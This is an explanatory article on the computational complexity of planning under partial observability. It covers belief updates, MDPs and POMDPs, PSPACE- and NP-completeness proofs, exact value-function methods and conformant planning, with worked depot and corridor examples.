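# The computational complexity of planning under partial observability and without sensing

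## What does it mean to plan without seeing the whole situation?

The "fog of war" is a common name for commanders' uncertainty about the enemy, and often about their own side, when they act. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz never wrote that phrase, though many people credit him with it. In *On War*, he wrote that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie "im Nebel einer mehr oder weniger großen Ungewißheit", in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. An older English translation has "clouds" instead of "fog". Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war* quotes the German alongside a different reading by Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, who took "fog of war" to mean that war has too many variables for a human mind to comprehend.

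Planning can be hard for two separate reasons: information is missing, or there is too much to work out. Computer scientists study how these obstacles combine in planning under partial observability, which means choosing actions when the planner, a person or a program, sees only part of the situation or none of it. Complexity theory measures how much time and memory such planning takes as problems grow. Its main results are that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, finding a plan that is certain to work can take doubly exponential time, and the general problem with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable. These terms and planning problems need definitions.

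### States, observations and beliefs

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) adds the usual condition, called the Markov assumption, that a state contains everything needed to predict what comes next, so knowing the past as well would not improve the prediction. An action is something the planner can do, and its effect often depends partly on chance. An observation is what the planner's sensors report, and it may fit several states. A policy, or plan, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything done and observed so far. The horizon is the number of steps over which one judges the plan.

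Suppose a depot stands at one of eight sites and the planner has no reason to favour any of them. The planner can read a sensor once and then send a patrol to one site, and the plan succeeds if the depot is there. The sensor indicates the true site with probability 0.65 and each of the other seven with probability 0.05. This problem has eight states (one for each site), eight observations (one for each site the sensor can indicate), nine actions (read the sensor, or send the patrol to one of the eight sites) and a horizon of two steps. A policy that starts with a reading has to fix a destination for each of the eight possible results, so even this small problem has 8^8 = 16,777,216 such policies.

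The planner's belief state is what it knows about the current state. In this example, it is a probability for each site, initially 1/8, or 0.125. Suppose the sensor then reports site 3. Using Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies each site's old probability by the probability of this reading if the depot were there, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Site 3 gets 0.125 × 0.65 = 0.08125. Each other site gets 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.00625, which makes 0.04375 for all seven. The total is 0.125, and dividing by it gives 0.65 for site 3 and 0.05 for each of the others.

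The belief in site 3 equals the sensor's accuracy only because the planner started with equal belief in every site. Had site 3 started at 0.02, with the rest spread evenly over the other sites, the same reading would have raised it to about 0.21. If the errors in the readings are independent, each reading multiplies the weight of the site it names by 13 relative to the rest, since 0.65 is thirteen times 0.05. Starting from equal beliefs, two readings that both name site 3 raise it to 169/176, or about 0.96. One reading for site 3 and one for site 5, in either order, leave those two at about 0.41 each.

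The depot stays where it is. In general an action changes the state as well, and the belief has to follow. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write the whole update as one formula:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a leads to s′. The sum over s gives the probability of being in s′ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O adjusts this probability for the observation, and dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

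In one example, a robot is in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. When the robot tries to move east, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, staying put if a wall is in the way. It starts with a belief of one third in each of the three identical squares. If it tries to move east once and doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 in square 1 and 0.45 each in squares 2 and 4. After a second such attempt, the beliefs are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has seen only identical squares, yet most of its belief is now in square 4, because if it had started in square 1 or 2, it would probably have reached the goal by now.

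In planning problems without probabilities, a belief state is the set of states that are still possible. This coarser description can lose a lot of information. In the depot example, the sensor can report any site, wherever the depot is, so all eight sites remain possible after a reading and the set is unchanged.

### Six planning problems

The models that researchers study differ in what the planner sees and in what they count as success.

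| Problem | Start and effects of actions | What the planner sees while acting | Form of the plan | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | Chance effects | The state, at every step | A rule from state and time to action | The highest expected reward |
| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | Chance effects, start known only as probabilities | Observations | A rule from past actions and observations to action | The highest expected reward |
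| Blind MDP | As in a POMDP | Nothing | A fixed sequence of actions | The highest expected reward |
| Classical planning | One known start, certain effects | Nothing, and it needs nothing | A fixed sequence of actions | Reaching the goal |
| Conformant planning | Several possible starts or effects | Nothing | A fixed sequence of actions | Reaching the goal in every case |
| Contingent planning | Several possible starts or effects | Observations | A plan that branches on observations | Reaching the goal in every case |

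An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities T and a reward for each action in each state. Finding the best policy is easy compared with the problems discussed below. The planner works backwards from the last step, and at each step finds, for every state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. If there are at most K states, K actions and K steps, this takes time on the order of K^4 (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*), because for each state at each step, the planner tries up to K actions and averages over up to K possible next states for each action.

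A POMDP adds a set of observations and the probabilities O with which they occur. Dobson and colleagues mention the game of Battleship, in which each shot reveals a little of the opponent's layout, and the treatment of a patient whose condition the doctor has to infer from a history. The model has no separate category of actions for looking. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action may change the world, yield information or do both, and that a good policy accounts for these effects together. For example, a robot that pauses to read a sign spends time to get information.

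If the sensor always gives the same reading, a POMDP becomes a blind MDP. The plan then has nothing to react to, so the policy is a list of actions fixed in advance. In the depot example, a blind planner has eight destinations to choose from, and each succeeds with probability 0.125. A planner who could see the depot would face an MDP and would succeed every time.

Over a fixed number of steps, a planner can add up the rewards. Over an infinite horizon, the sum may have no limit, so planners usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discounted sum as the expected total reward when the process has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. For problems with a goal and no deadline, Boutilier and colleagues warn that the plan most likely to reach the goal may be infinitely long if the planner cannot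 fully see the state. This happens in the depot example if readings are free and unlimited, because enough further readings always bring the chance of success closer to 1 without ever making it 1.

Classical planning is the oldest of the AI versions. Boutilier and colleagues describe it as a blind problem with an omniscient planner: the planner observes nothing as it acts, but it knows the start and can predict every effect, so observing would tell it nothing new. In conformant planning, the planner still cannot observe, and it may not know the start or be able to predict every effect. If there is one patrol and it can visit only one site, the depot problem has no conformant plan, because no site is certain to contain the depot. If the patrol can visit the sites in turn, it can go to site 1, then site 2, and so on to site 8. This plan works wherever the depot is, but it takes up to eight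 visits.

Contingent planning, which Boutilier and colleagues call conditional planning, allows the plan to branch. With a perfect sensor, the contingent plan is to take a reading and go to the site it indicates. With the 0.65 sensor, the reading does not help a planner who demands certainty, because it rules out no site, and the patrol must still be ready to make all eight visits. The same reading raises a POMDP planner's chance of finding the depot with a single visit from 0.125 to 0.65. Boutilier and colleagues also describe an intermediate requirement, which is to find any plan that reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold.

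### A POMDP as an MDP over beliefs

A planner in a POMDP may never be sure of the state, but it can always compute its belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to turn the POMDP into an MDP whose states are belief states. The conversion works because a belief state contains everything in the history that bears on the future. Given a belief and an action, the model determines the probability of each observation, and each observation leads by Bayes' rule to exactly one new belief. The current belief and the action therefore determine the probability of every next belief, so the Markov assumption holds for belief states too. In the depot example, reading the sensor leads from the even belief to one of eight new beliefs, each with probability 1/8 and each putting 0.65 on a different site.

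The reward for an action in a belief state is the average of its rewards in the underlying states, weighted by the probability the planner assigns to each state. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this average is the true expected reward, because beliefs updated correctly from a correct model equal the true probabilities of being in each state. This answers the objection that the planner seems to profit merely from believing it is in a good position, but only if the model is correct.

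A planner needs to keep track of more than the most probable state. Two planners may both think site 3 the likeliest, but one that gives it a probability of 0.13 has far more reason to take another reading before sending the patrol than one that gives it 0.65. The full belief state preserves that difference and still discards much of the history. Ten readings can come in 8^10 = 1,073,741,824 sequences, but only the number of times the sensor reported each site matters, which leaves 19,448 belief states. The reduction is so large because the depot never moves and every reading comes from the same sensor. Other problems don't allow this reduction, and the number of histories a planner may have to distinguish grows exponentially with the horizon. Dobson and colleagues call this by its usual name, the curse of history.

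The drawback of the conversion is that the new MDP has infinitely many states. With two underlying states, a belief can be any number from 0 to 1. With eight sites, it takes seven such numbers, and the eighth follows from them. The backward method for MDPs treats each state in turn, so it cannot run without changes. One response is to round the probabilities to a grid, but the number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of sites, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. In steps of 0.05, the grid has 888,030 points for eight sites and 3,247,943,160 for sixteen.

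For a finite horizon, the value of every belief state can also be described exactly, even though there are infinitely many of them. At the last step of the depot example, sending the patrol to site i succeeds with probability b(i), so the value of a belief state is the largest of its eight probabilities. Eight linear functions, one for each site, are therefore enough at that step. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a finite set of linear functions is enough at every finite horizon. They represent each plan as a tree that branches on the observations. The value of a fixed tree is a linear function of the belief, and the best achievable value at any belief is the maximum of these functions. The number of trees is finite, though it may be enormous.

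### What a complexity result states

A complexity result applies to a family of problem instances, not a single one. The depot problem with eight sites and a 0.65 sensor is one instance, and anyone who has solved it once can write down the answer. The general problem is to answer a question about any given POMDP, whatever its size. The question is usually yes-or-no, such as whether some policy has an expected reward of at least r. Theorists then ask how the time or memory needed by the best possible algorithm grows with n, the length of the POMDP's description. They consider polynomial growth, such as n^3, manageable and exponential growth, such as 2^n, unmanageable. At n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

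Complexity is usually measured by the hardest instance of each size, so a worst-case result may not describe typical instances, and a hard family of problems may contain large subsets that are easy. Hidden information alone does not make the computation hard. In the depot problem with one reading, the planner does N multiplications for N sites and picks the largest result, so the problem stays easy as the number of sites grows.

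Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. Every blind MDP is already a POMDP with a single possible observation, so any proof that planning for blind MDPs is hard also applies to POMDPs. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

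In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the everyday example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. This problem and tens of thousands of others, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, reduce to one another, so either all of them have a fast algorithm or none does.

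The classes that matter for planning, from the smallest to the largest, are these:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as one can quickly check that 300 given people are all friends.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
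- EXP contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in n.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with an exponential amount of memory.
- 2-EXP contains the problems that some algorithm solves in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^n).
- Undecidable problems lie outside all of these, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, whatever its time and memory.

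Each class contains the ones before it. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with m bits of memory has only about 2^m different configurations, so it must either stop within about that many steps or loop forever.

Theorists have known since the 1960s that P and EXP differ, so no EXP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm. That NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems also lack one is still a conjecture. A polynomial algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would imply P = NP, which few experts expect. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that P and NP differ at 96%.

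The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported, but completeness results still hold because they never relied on it.

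The episode also shows that a claim about asymptotic growth can have little bearing on practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the details of OpenAI's algorithm that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. Problems can also be easier in practice than their worst-case growth suggests. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that current programs solve, or nearly solve, many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and that a proof of NP-completeness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches.

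### Flat and compact encodings

Complexity theory measures how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its description, so the choice of encoding matters. A flat encoding lists every state, while a compact encoding describes states by variables, with n yes-or-no variables representing 2^n states. For a problem with ten variables, and so 1,024 states, a flat encoding needs a table of 1,024 × 1,024 transition probabilities for each action, which is more than a million numbers. A compact encoding may need only a few lines on how the action affects each variable. With twenty variables, the flat table has more than a trillion entries, while the compact description may be only twice as long.

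People who write problems for planning programs nearly always describe them compactly. Boutilier and colleagues use the running example of an office robot, where the state consists of the robot's location (five possibilities), the tidiness of a laboratory (five levels) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. These six variables define 400 states. A compact description depends on regularity in the problem, because a transition table without any pattern has no short description.

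The same problem can fall into different complexity classes under the two encodings, because running time is measured against the length of the input. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states takes polynomial time under a flat encoding but exponential time under a compact one, where n variables describe 2^n states. Classical planning is the standard example. With a flat encoding it amounts to finding a route through a map of states, which is in P, and with a compact encoding it is PSPACE-complete. The horizon raises the same issue. A horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write down, so a plan can be exponentially longer than the number that sets its length. A theorem about finite horizons therefore has to specify how large the horizon may be relative to the rest of the description.

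Hidden information adds another exponential increase to the size of the search space. When belief states are sets of states, N states give 2^N − 1 nonempty belief states, so the eight sites give 255. A problem with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 states and 2^1024 − 1 belief states, which is a 309-digit number. A planner that searched all of them would need time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

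## How hard is it to find the best plan for a fixed number of steps?

A planner with a fixed number of steps only has to search the belief states that can arise before the steps run out. This greatly reduces the memory needed but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't reduce the time enough to make planning with partial or no observations tractable. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies the problem by what the planner sees, for flat encodings and horizons no longer than the number of states. If the planner sees the state at every step, finding the best policy is P-complete. With partial observations it is PSPACE-complete, and with no observations it is NP-complete.

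MDPs, in which states are visible, are easy to solve, but theorists doubt that dividing the work among many processors could make solving them very fast. Every problem in P reduces to planning in an MDP, so such a method would give a similarly fast one for every problem in P. If all effects are certain, MDPs do have a fast parallel solution. A computer can join single steps into the best two-step routes between all pairs of states, join those into the best four-step routes, and so reach a horizon of 1,024 steps in ten rounds. This does not work with chance effects, because the planner can no longer choose the state in which the first half of its plan ends.

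### From a logical formula to a planning problem

The proof that partial observation makes the problem PSPACE-hard is a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas. One such formula is "there is an x1 such that, for all x2, (x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2)". Each variable is true or false, and each bracket is a clause. Longer formulas can alternate between "there is" and "for all" many times, and deciding whether they are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. A formula can be thought of as a game in which a player sets the "there is" variables and an opponent sets the "for all" variables, in order of appearance. The formula is true if the player can satisfy every clause whatever the opponent does.

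Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turn the formula into a POMDP in which chance replaces the opponent:

1. Chance picks one clause, with the same probability for each, and the planner never finds out which.
2. The variables then get their values in order. The planner sets each "there is" variable by choosing between two actions. Chance sets each "for all" variable with a fair coin, and the planner observes the result.
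3. After the last variable, the planner pays a cost of 1 if the hidden clause is unsatisfied and nothing if it is satisfied.

The planner can achieve an expected cost of zero exactly when the formula is true. If it is true, the planner can play the winning strategy from the game, which satisfies every clause, including the hidden one. If it is false, then under any policy some sequence of coin flips leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. With positive probability, that sequence occurs and the unsatisfied clause is the one picked at the start, so the expected cost is above zero. Coin flips can therefore replace a hostile opponent's moves here, because a single bad outcome is enough to make the expected cost positive.

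In the formula above, chance picks each of the two clauses with probability 1/2. If the planner makes x1 true, both clauses are satisfied and the cost is 0, whatever the value of x2. If it makes x1 false, exactly one clause fails, whichever way the coin sets x2. A true x2 leaves "x1 or not x2" unsatisfied, and a false x2 leaves "x1 or x2" unsatisfied. The failed clause is the hidden one with probability 1/2, so the expected cost is 1/2. The best policy therefore makes x1 true, and its cost of 0 confirms that the formula is true.

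The construction hides the chosen clause from the planner so that the planner has to satisfy all the clauses at once, as the formula requires. For example, the formula "there is an x1 such that (x1) and (not x1)" is false, but a planner who could see the chosen clause would set x1 to satisfy it and never incur a penalty. When the clause is hidden, the planner has to choose one value of x1 for both clauses, and the average penalty is 1/2.

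Hiding the clause also keeps the POMDP small. A formula with 50 variables has 2^50 possible assignments, or about 10^15. If each state included the whole assignment, the process would need at least that many states. In the POMDP, a state only needs to specify the hidden clause, the current variable, and whether the clause is satisfied yet. With 100 clauses, this gives 10,000 combinations, or a few times as many if the state also includes the latest value for the planner to observe. The formula can therefore be translated into a POMDP quickly, as a reduction requires.

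The planner can easily track its beliefs in this POMDP. Its observations don't depend on the hidden clause, so each of the 100 clauses keeps a probability of 0.01 to the end, and the planner can tell from the values so far which clauses are already satisfied. The hard part is choosing each value so that the planner can still respond well to every later sequence of coin flips, and the number of these sequences doubles with each "for all" variable.

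However, a false formula may raise the expected cost only slightly. Suppose it has 40 "for all" variables and 100 clauses, and a policy fails for only one sequence of flips and one clause. Its expected cost is 2^−40 × 0.01, or about 9 × 10^−15. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) use the gap between true and false formulas to show that estimating the best value is also PSPACE-hard, but only if the permitted error is exponentially small. The 1987 proof thus concerns exactly optimal plans, and its hard instances can depend on differences too small to notice in practice. It does not settle whether nearly optimal plans are easier to find, but in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) found that general guarantees of near-optimality are also hard to obtain.

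### Why polynomial memory is enough

The other half of the PSPACE-completeness result is that polynomial memory is enough to solve the problem. This may seem surprising, because just writing down the best policy can take exponential space. The planner can avoid that by computing the value of the best policy without ever storing the policy. Let V(b, t) be the highest expected reward from belief b with t steps left, with V(b, 0) = 0. Then

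V(b, t) = max_a [ r(b, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) V(b′, t − 1) ]

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief that follows from action a and observation o. An algorithm can evaluate this formula depth first. It picks an action and an observation, computes the new belief, and continues down that branch to the last step. It then adds the result to a running total, erases the branch and reuses the memory for the next one.

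With two actions, two observations and 100 steps, there are 4^100 branches, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Visiting them all would take far too long, but the algorithm has to store only about 100 belief states and their running totals at any moment. The numbers are also short enough to store. Brice and colleagues point out that if all transition probabilities are multiples of some fraction 1/C and rewards are whole numbers, every expected reward over k steps is a multiple of 1/C^k. Writing such a number takes only about k times as many digits as writing C.

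Brice and colleagues use the same idea for a harder problem, in which an adversary picks the starting state from a list and the planner wants the highest payoff it can guarantee. The planner may do better by randomising, but they show that it never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are possible starting states. Their algorithm guesses each policy one action at a time and stores only its payoff from each starting state. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, so having several possible starting states with no probabilities assigned to them does not move it to a higher complexity class.

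### Why a blind planner has an easier problem

Without observations, a plan is a list of actions. We can check whether a given plan is good enough by carrying the probabilities of the N states forward one step at a time, with about N² multiplications per step. The problem is in NP because the list is a short proof that can be checked this quickly. It is NP-hard because the reduction from formulas still works when every variable is a "there is" variable. The list of actions then assigns a value to each variable, and the plan has zero cost exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

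A policy that uses observations needs an entry for every history that might occur. With two possible observations, a ten-step policy has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries, compared with ten for a blind plan. A 100-step policy has about 1.3 × 10^30. With two possible actions, there are 1,024 ten-step blind plans and 2^1023 ten-step policies with observations, a number with 308 digits. Nobody knows a general way to prove that a good policy exists using a proof short enough to check quickly, and if PSPACE is larger than NP, there is none.

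A blind planner has an easier computation because it doesn't have to work through the many cases that sensors create, but it gets worse results. Consider the formula "for all x1 there is an x2 such that (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)", which is true because x2 can always be the opposite of x1. A planner that sees x1 can therefore achieve a cost of 0. A blind planner has to fix x2 in advance, so half the time it matches x1 and leaves one of the two clauses unsatisfied. That clause is the hidden one half the time, so the expected cost is 1/4.

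The complexity class depends on how many different situations a policy must cover. If actions and sensors are deterministic, each possible starting state leads to only one history under a given policy, so a problem with 100 possible starting states has at most 100 histories to cover, however long the plan. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that this deterministic version is in NP, even with partial observations.

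They also consider a sensor that works intermittently. At each step it reveals the exact state with some fixed probability and otherwise shows nothing. The planner's belief depends only on the last state it saw, when it saw it, and the actions it has taken since, which are determined by its policy. For 100 states and 100 steps, a policy needs at most a million entries, and the problem is NP-complete. If the sensor instead gives an ordinary partial observation whenever it fails to reveal the state, the number of histories can again grow exponentially with the number of steps. Bovy and colleagues prove that this version is PSPACE-hard, even if the sensor reveals the true state half the time. Giving the planner more information can thus put the problem into a higher complexity class. As in the 1987 proof, though, the hardness comes from demanding a perfect score. A perfect policy has to succeed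 even if the state stays hidden throughout, however unlikely that is, even when the probability is as small as 2^−100.

### No small, fast controller

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, some POMDPs have no optimal controller that runs in polynomial time and memory, however much computation is done in advance. So an engineer most likely can't, in general, run a supercomputer for a year on a POMDP and then install the result in a small controller that picks each optimal action quickly.

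The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for all". NP is at the first level, because its problems involve deciding whether there is a short proof that passes a quick check. Problems at the second level involve deciding whether there is a short A such that, for every short B, A and B together pass a quick check. Quantified formulas can alternate any number of times, and few theorists believe that all of them can be reduced to problems at the second level.

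Small, fast controllers would make that reduction possible. Suppose every POMDP built from a formula had an optimal controller whose description has polynomial length. The formula would then be true exactly when some controller satisfies the hidden clause for every sequence of coin flips and every choice of clause. Any single combination of controller, sequence and clause can be checked quickly by running the controller. The question therefore has one "there is" followed by one "for all", however many alternations the original formula had, so every problem in PSPACE would be in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

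The argument shows that the optimal policy itself may have no short description that a computer can use quickly, regardless of how anyone finds the controller. It concerns families of POMDPs as they grow, so it does not rule out an excellent controller for a particular machine. It also does not apply to a planner who wants only the best policy among those with short descriptions. Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) places that problem in a class between NP and PSPACE.

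### Computing the exact value function

The depth-first method finds the value of one starting belief, while the main exact method used in practice solves the problem for all beliefs at once. That method grew out of work that predates these complexity results. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the best achievable payoff is a piecewise linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and outlined an algorithm that uses this. Each linear piece is the value of one branching plan, or policy tree. Their example was a machine whose internal condition the operator can judge only from its output.

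A smaller version of the depot problem shows how the linear pieces arise. Suppose the depot is at one of two sites, the sensor identifies the right one with probability 0.8, and p is the planner's probability that the depot is at site 1. If the planner has to send the patrol at once, it succeeds with probability p by choosing site 1 and 1 − p by choosing site 2, so the value is the larger of these. If it can take a reading first, it can also send the patrol to the site the sensor indicates, which succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever p is. The value is then the largest of p, 0.8 and 1 − p, which has three linear pieces. The planner should follow the reading if p is between 0.2 and 0.8 and ignore it otherwise. The value function is convex, as Smallwood and Sondik proved it must be, and is highest at p = 0 and p = 1, where the planner already knows the site.

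A fourth way to use the reading is to go to the site that the sensor did not name. This succeeds with probability 0.2 and is never the best choice, so the planner can discard it. Such pruning can eliminate almost every plan. After five readings there are 32 possible sequences and 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a destination to each. Only seven of these are best for some value of p, because the best plans go to site 1 when the number of readings that name it reaches a threshold, and there are seven possible thresholds.

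Far more trees can remain useful in problems without this regularity. A tree for t steps consists of a first action and, for each observation, a tree for the remaining t − 1 steps. If V useful trees remain for t − 1 steps, Kaelbling and colleagues count A × V^Z candidates for t steps, where A is the number of actions and Z the number of observations. With two actions, two observations and no pruning, the number of trees for one to five steps is 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and 2,147,483,648. Each number is twice the square of the one before, so the growth is doubly exponential in the horizon.

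To decide whether to prune a tree, the algorithm checks whether the tree is best at any belief. This check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The simplest version of the method generates all the candidates before pruning, so its running time is exponential in the number of observations even when very few trees survive. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an alternative, the witness algorithm, which builds up the useful trees one by one. For each possible first action, it starts with a single tree and looks for a belief at which replacing one of the tree's branches would give a higher value. If it finds such a belief, called a witness, it adds the best tree for that belief and searches again. Otherwise, the set is complete.

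The witness algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of trees that are useful for each first action. That number can be exponentially larger than the number useful overall, although Kaelbling and colleagues say this seems rare in practice. If an algorithm always ran in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of trees useful overall, NP would equal RP, the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with errors on one side only. Few theorists expect the two classes to be equal. Even a perfect pruning method would have to store all the useful trees, and their number may grow exponentially with the horizon.

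In recent experiments by Brice and colleagues, running time depended much more on the horizon than on the number of states. They tested an exact solver for their version with an adversarial start. The solver works forward from the given starting states and discards plans that another plan beats. On a robot navigation problem with 48 states, 4 actions and 28 observations, it took 0.02 seconds for a horizon of two steps and 914 seconds for six. An earlier tool took 304 seconds for two steps and did not finish six within an hour. The longest horizon the new solver managed on any test problem was seven steps.

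### Compact descriptions and long horizons

The results so far assume a flat description and a short horizon. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) studied the problem without these assumptions in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*. They varied what the planner sees, how compact the description is and what type of policy the planner may use, and in almost every case they showed that the problem is complete for some complexity class. The results in an earlier version, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), range from logarithmic-space classes to EXPSPACE.

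The table gives the results for policies that may use the whole history. "Short" means a horizon polynomial in the length of the description, and "long" means an exponential one.

| Description and horizon | State visible | No observations | Partial observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | P-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact, short | PSPACE-complete | NP^PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
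| Compact, long | EXP-complete | NEXP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

For a compact description with a short horizon, planning is PSPACE-complete even when the planner sees everything. In the reduction from formulas, a state with 50 yes-or-no variables can contain the whole assignment, and the last step can check all the clauses at once, so the reduction no longer needs a hidden clause to keep the number of states small. Hiding the state does not raise the complexity class, because the depth-first method still works. A belief may cover 2^50 states, too many to store, but the algorithm can recompute each probability when it needs it by adding up the possible paths one at a time.

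Blindness still helps, since a short blind plan is still a short list of actions, but the list is now hard to check. The planner has to find the probability that the plan succeeds, which may involve adding up exponentially many possible outcomes. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows that this check is complete for PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible sequences of coin flips lead to a "yes". Finding the plan is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and then checking it with such a count. This class contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

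For long horizons, each complexity class for flat descriptions is replaced by its exponential counterpart. A compact problem with n variables and 2^n steps is a flat problem of exponential size, so P becomes EXP, PSPACE becomes EXPSPACE, and NP becomes NEXP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof of exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. Haslum and Jonsson's *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999) compares the NEXP result with conformant planning, where the plan must be certain to work and the complexity is different.

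A flat description can also come with a long horizon. The complexity of this case was open for three decades, even for visible states. Backward planning takes one pass for each step, so its running time is exponential in the number of digits that specify the horizon. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji and colleagues (2018) proved the problem EXP-complete, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, even though the process has few states and the best action often settles into a pattern. The usual proofs of EXP-hardness did not apply because they need exponentially many states as well as exponentially many steps. Balaji and colleagues started instead from the difficulty of repeating a small program of additions and maximum operations an exponential number of times, which is also what backward planning does. Every MDP is a POMDP, so the same problem with partial observations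 is at least as hard, but Brice and colleagues know of no result that determines its exact class.

Compact problems with long horizons are all at least EXP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. With partial observations, they also have no algorithm that uses only polynomial memory, because EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE. Nobody has proved that hiding part of the state makes any problem in the table harder. For compact descriptions with short horizons, the complexity class stays the same. In the other two rows, it changes from P to PSPACE or from EXP to EXPSPACE, and neither pair has been proved to differ.

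## How hard is it to find a plan that is certain to work, with no sensors or with some?

Many planning problems have no deadline but require a plan that succeeds in every possible case. Finding such a plan without sensors is called conformant planning. Suppose a robot is somewhere in a corridor of eight cells, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right, and has to end up in cell 3. It can move one cell left or right, stays put if it runs into a wall, and senses nothing, not even the wall. Moving left seven times takes it to cell 1 wherever it started, and moving right twice then takes it to cell 3.

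The belief state is the set of cells where the robot may be, which at first includes all eight. After one move left, it includes only cells 1 to 7, because a robot in cell 8 moves to cell 7 and none moves into cell 8. Each further move left removes another cell, until only cell 1 remains. Acting can thus remove uncertainty without sensing, but here it does so only because the wall makes different starting positions lead to the same cell. If the corridor were a ring, the robot could still be in any of the eight cells after every move, so no blind plan could guarantee that it ends in cell 3.

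The same approach can work when the effects of actions are uncertain too. *Basic Nondeterministic Examples* (LaValle, 2020) describes a robot in an L-shaped corridor of 19 tiles that has to get from the right-hand end of the bottom arm to the top of the left arm. Each attempted step carries it one, two or three tiles unless it reaches a dead end. Its uncertainty grows at first, since it may be on any of three tiles after one step left and any of five after two. But every step covers at least one tile, so nine steps left are certain to bring it to the corner, and nine steps up then bring it to the goal. *Gaining Information Without Sensors* (LaValle, 2020) describes a sequence of six tilts that rolls a ball to a chosen spot on a tray with barriers, wherever the ball starts.

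A conformant plan need not reveal the final state. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2016) gives the example of a spy in a hotel corridor who is at one of two neighbouring spots and has to hide quickly. Going right and then up leads to a hiding place from either spot, but the spy won't know which hiding place it is.

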